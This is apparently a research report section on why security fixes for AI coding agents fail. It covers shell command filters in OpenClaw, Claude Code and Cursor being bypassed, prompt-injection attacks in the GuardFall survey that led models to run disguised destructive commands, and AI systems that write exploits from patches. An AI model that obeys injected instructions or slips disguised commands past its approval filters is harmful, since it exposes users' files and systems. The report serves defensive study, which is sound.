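n8n's developers struggled to filter JavaScript, and the makers of coding agents have had similar trouble with the shell, the program that runs typed commands. A coding agent uses the shell to run tests, install packages and manage files, usually with all the permissions of the person who started it. Approving every command by hand is tedious, so many agents have a filter that decides from a command's text whether it may run without approval. Researchers repeatedly got past such filters in 2025 and 2026.

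### Why text doesn't determine what a shell does

A shell rewrites a command before running it. It removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs nested commands and inserts their output. A filter that searches the original text for a forbidden word can miss one that appears only after these steps.

A filter could try to repeat the shell's steps, but some values exist only once the command is running. Even a command in plain words can be hard to judge, because some programs are harmless with one option and destructive with another, and many can start other programs. A command that runs a project's tests does whatever the project's files specify, and an attacker may have written those files.

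An allowlist of commands protects less than an allowlist of classes does in deserialization, because allowing a program allows everything it can do. A user who allows a file-search program, for example, may also have allowed it to delete the files it finds.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by starting a program directly with a list of arguments, so that no shell rewrites the text, but this leaves the program's own dangerous options available. A sandbox enforced by the operating system gives broader protection because it limits which files and servers a command can reach, regardless of the command's text.

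### 77 advisories for OpenClaw's command filter

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack. It came out in November 2025 under another name and became very popular after its relaunch in January 2026, before its developers had a mature process for handling security reports. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) of Texas A&M University classified the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April.

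They attributed 77 of the advisories to the command filter. The only parts of OpenClaw with more were the gateway that connects its components (121) and the connections to messaging platforms (119). They traced the 77 to one assumption, that software can identify what a command will do by parsing its text.

The study closely examines three of these flaws, which the developers patched between 22 and 24 February. In one, the filter and the shell interpreted a line break differently. In another, the filter did not account for programs that contain many tools, so a user who approved such a program for one task also approved it for others. In the third, the filter blocked the full name of a dangerous option but accepted an abbreviation of it.

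The developers fixed the three flaws separately. For the program with many tools, they had to write a new module, because the existing code handled only a short list of programs known to start other programs. These examples support the diagnosis well, but the study doesn't describe the other 74 in the same detail. It recommends that OpenClaw consider running allowed commands without a shell.

Many of the flaws behind the 77 advisories existed side by side from the start, and researchers reported them in quick succession, so the advisories can't be counted as 77 failed fixes. The first wave of reports, up to 16 February, produced 73 advisories across the whole of OpenClaw. Another 150 followed by the end of the month, while the developers were still merging patches for the first wave. An attack reported before a fix existed can't count as a failure of that fix. Counting failures would require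 comparing each advisory with the fixes released before it and working out what those fixes were meant to stop, which Suwansathit and colleagues did not set out to do.

A second study of OpenClaw shows how closely its later flaws resembled earlier ones. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote search rules based on the oldest 229 of 446 advisories, then ran them on the vulnerable code behind the other 217, which they had collected after finishing the rules. In one scanning tool, the new rules found 66.8% of the later flaws, compared with 21.7% for the tool's standard rules. In another, they found 75.1%, compared with 13.8%.

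Most of the later flaws therefore followed a pattern that the developers could have looked for, though that makes them variants, not necessarily failed fixes. The rules were also broad, and when Zhang and colleagues tried them on current code, people had to sort through many false alarms. A high score thus partly reflects how much code the rules flagged.

### Checks scattered across the program

Suwansathit and colleagues traced many of the 470 advisories to a wider problem: OpenClaw had no shared security check that every request had to pass. Its developers had instead put checks at each call site (a place in the code that starts a sensitive operation), so repairing one call site did not protect the others.

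OpenClaw supported 15 messaging platforms and used separate code for each to check whether a sender was on the owner's list of trusted people. Thirteen advisories describe the same mistake in this code. It compared the list with a display name or username that the sender could change, so a stranger could take a trusted person's name and give the agent orders. The platforms also provide permanent account numbers, and the study argues that one shared function using those numbers would have prevented all 13 flaws.

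The developers fixed these flaws by removing code. For Nextcloud Talk and Telegram, they deleted the branch that accepted names and kept the one that accepted account numbers. One Telegram test had checked that a username on the list gave access, so they reversed it to check that a username no longer does. In Nextcloud Talk, the deletion also changed the function's declared return type, so the compiler now reports an error if any remaining code checks for a match by name.

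Removing the feature left no check for an attacker to bypass, just as n8n protected its forms by deleting the second evaluation. The removal also risked locking out people whose lists contained usernames. For Telegram, the developers wrote a repair tool that looks up each username and replaces it with the account number.

By contrast, a fix to OpenClaw's container sandbox added 691 lines and removed six. OpenClaw had been passing container settings to Docker, the software that runs the containers, without checking them. The new code includes a blocklist of folders that a container may not open. Some check was clearly necessary, but a blocklist can miss a dangerous folder, so this fix seems more likely to need another fix later.

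Scattered checks also let attackers combine flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a chain of three flaws in and around the gateway. A tool call could make OpenClaw connect to an outsider's server and reveal an access token. Whoever held the token could rewrite the list of approved commands and then run a command from it. The developers fixed each flaw where it occurred. Any one of these fixes would probably have broken the chain, but Suwansathit and colleagues argue that local fixes leave the program open to new combinations, because no single check covers a request all the way from the model's tool call to the shell. This is plausible, though they describe only one chain and do not show another forming after the fixes.

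### Changes to Claude Code and Cursor

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs most commands. Commands that its filter classifies as read-only can run without permission, and Anthropic has had to fix this exception several times.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's notice of 4 August 2025 about a parsing error that let an untrusted command run without approval. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), Anthropic disclosed two weeks later that the list of safe commands was too broad, so an attacker could have the agent read a file and send its contents over the network. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) and OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025) record further parsing errors, which Anthropic disclosed in September and November. An attacker generally needed prompt injection to exploit these flaws.

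Another notice, on 3 December, attributed CVE-2025-66032 to errors in parsing shell commands (GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025)). The CVE covers eight separate ways past the filter, and RyotaK (2026) reports in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* that Anthropic responded in version 1.0.93 by replacing its blocklist with an allowlist. Even after this change, Anthropic disclosed another parsing error in February 2026, this time involving a file-search command (GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026)).

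None of these notices describes an earlier fix as incomplete. As with Jackson and n8n, whether the later flaws are variants or show that earlier fixes failed depends on what each fix was meant to do.

In October 2025 Anthropic also began to rely less on judging commands by their text. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox that uses the operating system to restrict which files a command can change and which servers it can contact. The restrictions also apply to any program the command starts. Anthropic argues that an agent needs both restrictions, because an agent with open network access could send out private files, and one that can change any file could escape the sandbox. Its *Sandboxing* documentation describes this as setting boundaries in advance instead of asking about each command.

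One reason for the change was that people stop reading permission prompts. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users had approved about 93% of them and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. The 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions a coding agent proposes are presumably harmless. A sandbox limits the damage when the filter or the user wrongly lets a command through, though it doesn't make the filter more accurate.

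Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is a clearer case of a failed first fix. By default it asked users to approve every command, but they could let commands on an allowlist run automatically. According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-54131*, an attacker could bypass the allowlist in versions before 1.3 by nesting one command inside another. NVD's *CVE-2025-54131* dates the record to 1 August 2025.

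Three days before that date, the security company HiddenLayer had told Cursor about another bypass, which used a different shell feature. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) lists versions from 1.3.4 up to, but not including, 2.0 as affected. The fix in 1.3 was supposed to stop commands outside the allowlist from running without approval, but its check was too narrow and such commands could still run. HiddenLayer received confirmation of a new fix on 5 November, 99 days after its report.

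Cursor told HiddenLayer that the allowlist is "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its sandbox, which then worked only on macOS. LangChain had similarly ended the series of PALChain fixes by no longer promising that its filter would stop hostile code. Under the weaker promise, another bypass of Cursor's allowlist might not count as a failed fix, but it would be just as dangerous to someone relying on the allowlist. Responsibility is also disputed for Semantic Kernel. In *The Orchestration Trust Gap*, Ponte (2026) claims to have bypassed the fix for CVE-2026-25592, though most of the versions named are older than the official fix. Ponte also reports that Microsoft closed the case as "Developer Error".

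### The GuardFall survey of eleven agents

After finding a way past the filter in one open-source agent, the security company Adversa AI checked ten other popular coding agents for the same weakness. It published the survey, *GuardFall*, on 30 June 2026. Where an agent had a filter, the testers ran the filter's own code on dangerous commands disguised in up to five general ways. They also tried live attacks in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 controlled the agent and read hostile instructions in places such as project files.

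Ten of the eleven agents were exposed in at least one common configuration.

| How the agent handles commands | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A filter compares the raw text with forbidden patterns | 3 | Nearly all disguised commands passed |
| A filter splits the command into words before comparing | 2 | 2 of 13 passed in one agent, 4 of 18 in the other |
| No filter; the user approves commands | 3 | No protection once automatic approval is on |
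| Commands run in a container | 2 | Protected until the user switches to running them directly on the computer |
| A filter follows several of the shell's own steps (Continue) | 1 | None of 21 passed without a question to the user |

Adding patterns to the blocklists would not have solved the problem in any of the ten. Continue's filter did better largely because it asks the user for approval when it can't determine what a command will do, such as when the command contains a variable. It splits the text into words as a shell would and examines nested commands separately, but it still misses some nested commands and some programs that become dangerous only with certain options.

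Continue also asks about the many harmless commands that contain variables. In the command-line version, people who tire of the questions can use an automatic mode that treats any command needing approval as approved. In the live test, Continue's default mode blocked or asked about all 24 attacks. In automatic mode, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, and the filter still blocked the other six.

The attacks worked only if the model followed the hostile instruction and someone had turned on automatic approval or turned off the container, as people commonly do when an agent runs unattended. The model refused when the testers asked for a destructive command directly, but it often complied when the same command looked like a routine part of the project.

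Adversa AI tested designs as they stood in the spring of 2026, and no one had yet tried to fix many of the weaknesses, so ten out of eleven is not a failure rate for fixes. The survey is more useful for predicting which repairs will last. A maintainer who adds one more pattern to a filter that compares raw text will probably have to repair it again. Adversa AI recommends that maintainers publish a set of test commands and run it before every release. These tests would catch regressions and known ways to disguise a command, but not ones that nobody has thought of.

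### PraisonAI's third loading route

Most of these command filters failed because their checks were too narrow. PraisonAI, an open-source agent framework, is a well-documented case of a missed code path. It loads and runs tools that developers write in a local Python file. An attacker who can influence that file, or the name of the tool to load, may be able to run code. The maintainers' fix for this flaw, CVE-2026-40287, was to refuse to load local tools unless the person running PraisonAI had explicitly turned the feature on.

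The maintainers added this guard to two loading routes but missed a third, in the code that lets a template replace an agent's tools. The same kind of file still ran without permission when a different function loaded it. This flaw later received its own number, CVE-2026-44334, and its advisory describes it as a "patch bypass" of the earlier one.

Garware, an independent researcher, used this case to test whether replaying the original attack could make a flaw look fixed while the rule was still broken. The experiment compared the route in the original report with the one the maintainers had missed, both in the same release. Garware chose the second route by reading the source code rather than by rewording the original attack.

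The test placed a harmless Python file where PraisonAI would look for tools. If PraisonAI loaded the file, the file wrote a marker containing a random code for that run, so one left over from an earlier run couldn't cause a false result. Garware ran each measurement in a separate process because Python keeps loaded files in memory, and one test could otherwise have affected the next.

Each route also had its own control, the permitted action that has to succeed before Garware accepts a clean result. Here, PraisonAI had to load the file when local tools were turned on. Every run ended in one of three verdicts:

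- **Violation:** the control worked, and the forbidden action also succeeded.
- **No violation observed:** the control worked, and the forbidden action had no effect.
- **Inconclusive:** the control failed.

The second verdict doesn't mean the software is safe, since a different input or route might still succeed. The third is deliberately cautious. If a forbidden action succeeds but the control fails for an unrelated reason, the verdict is still inconclusive, so the method can miss a real violation.

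Garware then checked the test itself in 14 scenarios. Two were healthy runs, and 12 had faults such as a missing function, a failed control or an old marker. The test gave the expected verdict in all 14, and none of the faulty runs reported that PraisonAI was fixed.

With local tools turned off, the three releases gave these results:

| PraisonAI version | Route in the original report | Route the maintainers missed |
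|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

Someone who replayed only the original attack on version 4.6.31 would have concluded that the flaw was gone. The maintainers closed the missed route in 4.6.32.

The first row shows that the fix had already failed in another way. The advisory information for CVE-2026-40287 lists 4.5.139 as the fixed version, but Garware examined the published packages and found that the guard first appeared in 4.5.140. Langflow 1.8.2 also lacked the fix it was supposed to contain.

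The experiment did not reproduce a complete attack. Garware put the file in place and called the loading functions directly, whereas a real attacker would have needed another way to plant the file and trigger the loading. Garware did all the runs, with help from AI, and nobody else has repeated them. However, the official advisory for CVE-2026-44334 independently confirms the main finding that the first fix missed a route.

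### Langroid, Agno and CrewAI

Garware used the same kind of control to test five more fixes in three other agent frameworks. In each case, the older version broke the rule, and Garware observed no violation in the newer one.

| Framework and CVE | Security rule | Violation | No violation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langroid, CVE-2026-50181 | File tools stay in their folder | 0.63.0 | 0.64.0 |
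| Langroid, CVE-2026-54769 | An expression can't reach dangerous Python functions | 0.65.1 | 0.65.2 |
| Langroid, CVE-2026-54771 | Only an authorised sender can start a tool | 0.65.2 | 0.65.3 |
| Agno, CVE-2026-76832 | The Python tool reads only inside its folder | 2.3.23 | 2.3.24 |
| CrewAI, CVE-2026-37007 | The file-writing tool stays in its folder | 1.11.0 | 1.11.1 |

These five tests were weaker than the one on PraisonAI. They covered inputs beyond the published example, such as another way of writing a file path, but not separate routes to the same operation. For the last two Langroid flaws in the table, Garware also sent a hostile message through the framework's normal processing and got the same verdicts, which is better evidence that an attacker could have reached the vulnerable code.

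Two earlier fixes to Langroid's expression evaluator had strengthened its default mode. CVE-2026-54769 concerned a separate mode, which developers were supposed to use only with trusted input. Garware did not count the earlier fixes as failures because they had never covered that mode. The flaw is still easy to mistake for a failed fix, because its advisory has "incomplete" in the title and would probably turn up in a search for that word.

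A vulnerability database can wrongly imply that a version is safe even when the maintainers have made no false claim, as happened with CrewAI. The official record linked to the code change but named no fixed release. Other databases inferred that the flaw affected versions up to 1.10.2rc1, a test release, and so implied that later versions were safe. Garware found that 1.11.0 was still vulnerable. CrewAI's maintainers had not declared that version fixed, so it doesn't count as a failed first fix, but a scanner relying on the inferred range would not have flagged it.

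One failed fix among six cases does not imply a failure rate of 17%, because Garware selected the cases by hand, looking for recent flaws that were testable offline and had clear versions from before and after the fix. PraisonAI's fix suited the experiment because it was already known to have failed. The tests did not search for missed routes, so the other five fixes could have left some open too. To measure a rate, a researcher would need a random sample of fixes to agent frameworks, as Li and Paxson had for ordinary software, and an equally thorough search for missed routes in each.

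## AI systems that find flaws and write fixes, 2024–2026

Searching for routes that a fix missed takes many hours of reading code, which is probably why few people do it for released fixes. AI systems can now do much of this work, and much of the variant hunting researchers used to do by hand.

An attacker can start this search as soon as the fix is public. The maintainer can search before release and can also have an AI system write the fix. Whether AI makes failed first fixes more or less common therefore depends largely on who searches first and how good the AI-written fixes are.

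### Searching from a known flaw

Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind, started by looking for variants of known flaws. According to SecurityWeek, its developers gave it a recently patched flaw and asked it to find a similar one in recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine. It found a memory error that attackers could have exploited. Google Project Zero (2024) reported the error in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the code reached an official release.

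The team started from patched flaws because attackers kept exploiting variants of them and fuzzers weren't catching those variants (quoted in Willison, 2024). The team also reasoned that a patched flaw gives a model a specific idea to test, that a similar mistake probably exists nearby, while an open-ended search gives it little guidance.

In July 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had helped find a critical SQLite flaw known only to attackers, who were about to use it. *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (November 2026), reports that developers had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws on Big Sleep's public tracker by the end of October.

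The strongest systems can now find flaws without starting from a known one. In May 2026, independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic offers only to selected partners. The model also found flaws in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Cheaper systems soon followed. In October, a public tool running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, examined one production codebase, and 94.5% of its reports proved true.

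These percentages measure how many of the reported flaws were real, but a maintainer checking a fix most needs to know how many flaws the systems missed. An AI search that finds no second route gives some reassurance, though Lbath and colleagues note that nobody knows how many flaws such systems miss in real software.

AI systems can also use a published fix to write an attack. Mythos Preview wrote working browser exploits from public patches within hours, and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out. These exploits threaten people who haven't installed the fix, so they don't bypass it, but studying the patch is also the first step towards a bypass.

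Google says an AI framework has since turned security patches into exploits outside the laboratory, with no human involved (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, adds that state-backed groups and criminals are adopting frameworks in which several AI agents work together, to speed up their intrusions.

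### More reports, fixed at the old pace

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records of disclosed flaws from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. In each quarter of 2026, only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records name an AI system as the finder, but most records name no tool, so the true share of flaws found by AI is probably higher.

Maintainers don't seem to be fixing flaws any faster. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. In the latest quarter it reached 148 days, though that figure is based on 28 cases from six weeks.

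This median is a poor test of what AI has changed, because it may reflect the Zero Day Initiative's 120-day deadline more than how fast vendors can work, and none of the sampled advisories credits an AI system. Chrome's records show that its developers fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, down from 50 in 2020–2023, and fixed reports that credited an AI system in 16 to 26 days.

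Many reports never lead to a fix at all, especially when a programme sends them in bulk to outside maintainers.

| Programme | How it sent reports | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | Selected | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected | 62 | 58% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

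Some of the bulk reports are recent, and the programmes looked at different software, so how the reports were sent can't explain the whole gap. Bulk reports also had a low fix rate before language models. Developers fixed 26% of those from syzbot, an automated tester for the Linux kernel, within 90 days. But a maintainer with hundreds of open reports presumably has less time to check each fix for missed routes, so the volume of reports could lead to more failed first fixes even if nobody's skill has declined.

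A maintainer whose fix misses an attack route also can't assume that no one else will notice it. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

### Attacks within hours and a median of days

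Attackers exploited CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in Langflow, about 20 hours after its disclosure. Someone was probing for CVE-2026-44338, a flaw in PraisonAI, less than four hours after its disclosure. Yet Lbath and colleagues found no clear decrease in the time to attack. For flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median gap between record and listing was two to five days each year from 2022 to 2026.

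These findings are compatible. With a median of two to five days, half of the listings came sooner, and 24% to 30% came on or before the day of the record, so an attack after 20 hours is fast but not extraordinary. Agent frameworks are also a tiny part of all software, so attackers could hit every one of them within hours without changing the overall median.

The measurements differ too. The review measures the time from when the CVE record appears to when CISA has reliable evidence of an attack and lists the flaw. Probes don't count as attacks, because someone may only be looking for vulnerable servers. The record can also appear well after the fix, as happened with n8n, which gives attackers extra time that the review's measurement leaves out.

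By contrast, Google's Mandiant estimates that the average time from patch to first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, meaning that the first observed attack came, on average, a week before the patch. Most of the fall happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't be the main cause.

The review's attack data ends in mid-July 2026, so it could have missed a more recent change. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady figures up to then, and the records fit both. Defenders may have kept up with a larger number of flaws, or attackers may not yet have used AI at scale.

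When a first fix fails, the long wait for a second one probably matters more than whether attackers need five days or five hours to exploit the flaw. Cursor took 99 days to confirm a new fix after HiddenLayer reported a bypass, and OpenAI took 81 days after Radware reported one. An attacker who spent a week studying either flaw would still have had more than two months to use it.

### Patches for six difficult flaws

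AI could shorten that wait if it wrote good fixes. In August 2026, 1Password tested AI-written fixes for six recently disclosed flaws that each needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. Two were in AI software: Spring AI, a Java framework for AI applications, and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. The others were in Linux, Chrome, the messaging software ActiveMQ and the mail server Exim.

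The researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each write 540 patches per flaw, with instructions of varying accuracy. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official patch, leaving 6,080.

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else important | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
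| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most of the patches in the last row were incomplete. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, 49.3% of all patches left the flaw exploitable, 2.3% fixed it but added a new one, and 2.2% left it exploitable and added a new one. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* quotes the researchers as saying that the models often covered only some of the vulnerable code paths, the same mistake PraisonAI's maintainers made.

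More than a third of the successful patches were also fragile: they blocked the way to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. For Spring AI, both models often neutralised certain characters in the user's input before it reached an unsafe expression evaluator. The correct fix was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one. n8n's developers spent months on the first approach before moving to something like the second. If the fragile patches don't count as successes, fewer than 31% of all the patches were sound, and some of those still changed the program's behaviour.

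Even with carefully checked guidance about the flaw and its fix, the share of clean patches rose to only 31%. Wrong guidance lowered it to 15%, so a maintainer who misreads the cause of a flaw will probably get a bad patch from the model too.

1Password deliberately chose hard cases, so these figures shouldn't be compared directly with the failure rate of roughly one in ten for ordinary software fixes, most of which are simpler. Critics also told the company that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. CyberScoop notes that the study left out Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 series are now available. Newer models probably do better, but nobody has published results for them on these six flaws.

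### Filtering the text or securing the operation

In agent frameworks, the model often produces the harmful text. For *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), Ma, Rong and colleagues collected 41 flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a model's output or decisions, for example when a program runs code or a database query that the model wrote. They tested five repair tools on these flaws, running each tool with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5.

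On average, the tools repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws that depended on a model's output, compared with about 37% of 75 other flaws in AI software. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41. The tools did relatively well when a program passed the model's code straight to an evaluator, because the dangerous line is easy to spot. They did worst on database queries, tool calls and the display of model output, where a repair has to distinguish harmful uses of a feature from legitimate ones.

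One failed repair was for a flaw in LlamaIndex that let a model create files on the server by writing a database query. The repair tool's fix searched each query for dangerous keywords, which also blocked harmless queries that contained one of those words in a name. LlamaIndex's own developers had used a database engine feature that refuses the dangerous action however the query is written.

The other case was ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface that displayed web code from a model without cleaning it. The repair tool's fix cleaned messages in the function that normally prepares them for display. This stopped three versions of the attack, but messages already formatted for display skipped that function. The official fix cleaned everything at the point of display, so it covered every message.

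Ma and colleagues conclude that the tools try to fix such flaws by filtering output, but the danger arises at the operation that receives that output. People made the same mistake with PALChain and with the command filters in coding agents, so it isn't unique to AI. The models may have learned it from the many narrow fixes in public code, though the study didn't test that.

It is less certain that model output itself makes these flaws harder to repair. The official patches for the 41 flaws changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the other 75, so the flaws may be harder to repair because they need larger fixes. The difference in odds of success also shrank by about half when Ma and colleagues adjusted for programming language, severity and other factors together.

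### PatchBench

Most earlier tests of AI-written patches checked only whether the original attack still worked. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, found that this made the tools look far better than they were. On SEC-bench, an older test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of tasks. But across three leading agents, about a quarter of the patches closely resembled the developers' published fixes, which the models may have memorised. Codex also tended to add a check where the program crashed, even when the mistake was somewhere else.

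PatchBench, released in September 2026, makes both shortcuts harder. It contains 213 memory-related and similar flaws from 32 C and C++ projects, all chosen because the correct fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report. The researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so a memorised patch no longer fits.

Fuzzers then generated other inputs that trigger the same flaw, as well as harmless inputs. A patch has to stop every crash, match the results of a hand-checked reference patch on the harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests.

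| Requirement | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Average of 11 agents |
|---|---|---|
| The original input no longer causes a crash | 97.2% | 83.1% |
| Related inputs don't either | 81.7% | 65.9% |
| The program also still behaves correctly | 59.2% | 45.3% |

Codex had the best overall score. Replaying only the original input would have put its failure rate at about 3%, but testing related inputs as well raises it to 18%. The simpler test would have missed roughly five out of six patches that left the flaw in place. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed PatchBench, 41 added an incomplete check near the crash, which is effectively a narrow check.

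Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted Codex's score by only about two points, and all 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks. PatchBench is harder than everyday patching because its flaws were selected for having distant causes, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 59.2% is not an estimate of how often its patches would work in practice.

### What counts as fixed

Studies of AI-written patches disagree partly because they define a successful fix differently. For example, *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested 319 patches for 64 Java flaws by replaying known attacks and running each project's tests. Only 24.8% passed everything, and 51.4% failed on both security and function. The study used an older model. A stricter test would presumably have rejected more patches.

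| Test | What it accepts as fixed | Would it catch a narrow check? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | The original crash stops | No |
| Al-Maamari | Known attacks fail and the project's tests pass | Seldom |
| 1Password | All known ways to exploit the flaw fail | Often, though fragile patches still count as fixes |
| Ma and colleagues | Several versions of the attack fail and normal features work | Often |
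| PatchBench | Generated attack inputs fail and behaviour matches a reference patch | Usually |

Even PatchBench accepts some bad patches. Shen and colleagues read the patches it had accepted from two of the agents and found that about 7% left part of the underlying mistake in place. PatchBench also sends all its inputs for each flaw through one test program, so it could miss a route to the flaw that starts elsewhere, as PraisonAI's third loading route did.

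Ma and colleagues' test has a different weakness. They kept a version of an attack only if the official fix blocked it, so if the official fix was itself a failed first fix, a patch with the same hole would pass.

Results look much better in real use than in any of these tests. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. OpenAI's Defense Factory service finds and repairs flaws for selected partners, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that they had rolled back only 0.53% of its fixes. Based on this evidence, Lbath and colleagues rate the best patching systems as equal to experts.

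That rating probably understates how often fixes fail. Developers roll back a patch when they notice it has broken something, and an incomplete fix usually breaks nothing. For example, n8n's patch of 23 December 2025 needed no rollback, but Pillar bypassed it the next day. The Defense Factory also discards patches that fail its checks, so its figure describes the whole process, whereas 1Password measured every patch the models produced.

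Discarding bad patches requires a reliable reviewer, but Lbath and colleagues found that patch checking had the least evidence of any task. In one test on fixes for real CVEs, a model's verdict matched a careful human reading 85% of the time. If one fix in ten were bad and the model misjudged good and bad fixes at the same rate, then out of 100 fixes it would correctly flag eight or nine of the ten bad ones and wrongly flag 13 or 14 good ones, so most of its warnings would be false.

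A reviewer that has to demonstrate a working attack would raise fewer false alarms, because the maintainer can run the attack to confirm that it works. Anthropic similarly advised 1Password to check patches by running the program instead of only reading the code, and to leave the final decision to a human expert for now.

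## An estimate for agent frameworks and a forecast to 2028

Nobody appears to have published a failure rate for first fixes in agent frameworks. Garware tested the most relevant cases but makes no claim about how common failed fixes are. Afonso and colleagues cover more software. Even without OpenClaw, 34% of the 2026 advisories in their data repeated a class of flaw already patched in the same package, though not all of those repeats are failed fixes.

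There also seems to be no count of advisories that name an earlier CVE as incompletely fixed, and such a count would be too low. Six well-documented failures in agent software have a later record that acknowledges the link to the earlier CVE: three for PALChain and one each for LangChain's prompt templates, LlamaIndex and PraisonAI. At least six others have no such record, including failures in langchain-core, n8n, Cursor and Langflow. Tracing the links by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues collected all 602 advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026 and couldn't recover the code change that fixed the flaw for 130 of them.

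The estimate below is therefore this report's own. It combines measurements from other software with some judgements, and a reader who disagrees with a judgement can change its value and recalculate the estimate.

### Why the famous chains can't supply the rate

Well-known chains of bypasses, such as those in WebLogic, Struts and Jinja2, are a biased sample for estimating the failure rate, because they are famous for their failed fixes. In every one of them the first fix failed, and if all but the last fix in each chain count as failures, almost 90% of the fixes failed.

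An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 100 projects each fix one flaw, every fix has a 20% chance of failing, and each project keeps going until a fix holds. On average, 80 projects need one fix, 16 need two, and four need three or more. If writers remember only those last four projects, they will find a failure rate of 100% for first fixes and about 69% for all fixes, instead of the true 20%.

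Real chains are worse than this example because a project that responds to each bypass by adding another blocklist entry is repeating a method that has already failed. The chains are good evidence of what happens after a filter has failed once, but we can infer very little from them about ordinary fixes that got no publicity.

### Starting from ordinary software

This section estimates the share of first fixes released for agent frameworks in 2026 that have failed, including unnoticed failures. A reasonable starting point is 10%. Li and Paxson's sample implies that 7% to 11% of security fixes in ordinary software were faulty, and replaying known exploits against JavaScript packages gave about 10%.

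The first adjustment is for the kind of flaw. Afonso and colleagues' data gives the share of recorded fixes that didn't pass their test in each of four classes:

| Class of flaw | Recorded fixes | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 136 | 21% |
| Command injection | 180 | 16% |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside a folder) | 256 | 12% |
| Prototype pollution (altering JavaScript's built-in objects) | 375 | 12% |

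These percentages are a little too high because they include 41 fixed versions that no longer install, but they are still useful for comparing classes. The failure rate for code injection was about one and a half times the average of 14%, while command injection was slightly above average and path traversal slightly below.

Replaying one exploit probably understates the difference for filters, because a filter can block that exploit and still accept other wordings of it. The estimate therefore doubles the starting rate for fixes that filter code, commands or expressions. That factor is a judgement and the least certain number in the calculation. For fixes to path checks, the starting rate is multiplied by 0.9. For missing permission checks, it is unchanged, because Afonso and colleagues didn't study them as a class.

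### Correcting for failures that nobody has found

Most fixes to agent frameworks are less than two years old, so many of their failures haven't come to light. Suppose that a share *F* of fixes has failed and that half of those failures become public within *h* years. If discovery continues at a steady rate, the share known to have failed after *t* years is

*F* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*))

The result depends heavily on *h*. In Li and Paxson's sample, developers took a median of half a year to correct an incomplete fix. If *h* is also half a year for agent frameworks, and 5% of fixes are known to have failed after six months, then about 10% have failed in total. If *h* is two years, the same 5% would mean about 31%.

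New evidence makes a longer delay plausible. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) wrote several attacks by hand for each of 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects, then ran them against both the vulnerable version and the official fix. For 40 of the flaws, at least one attack on the same weakness worked on both.

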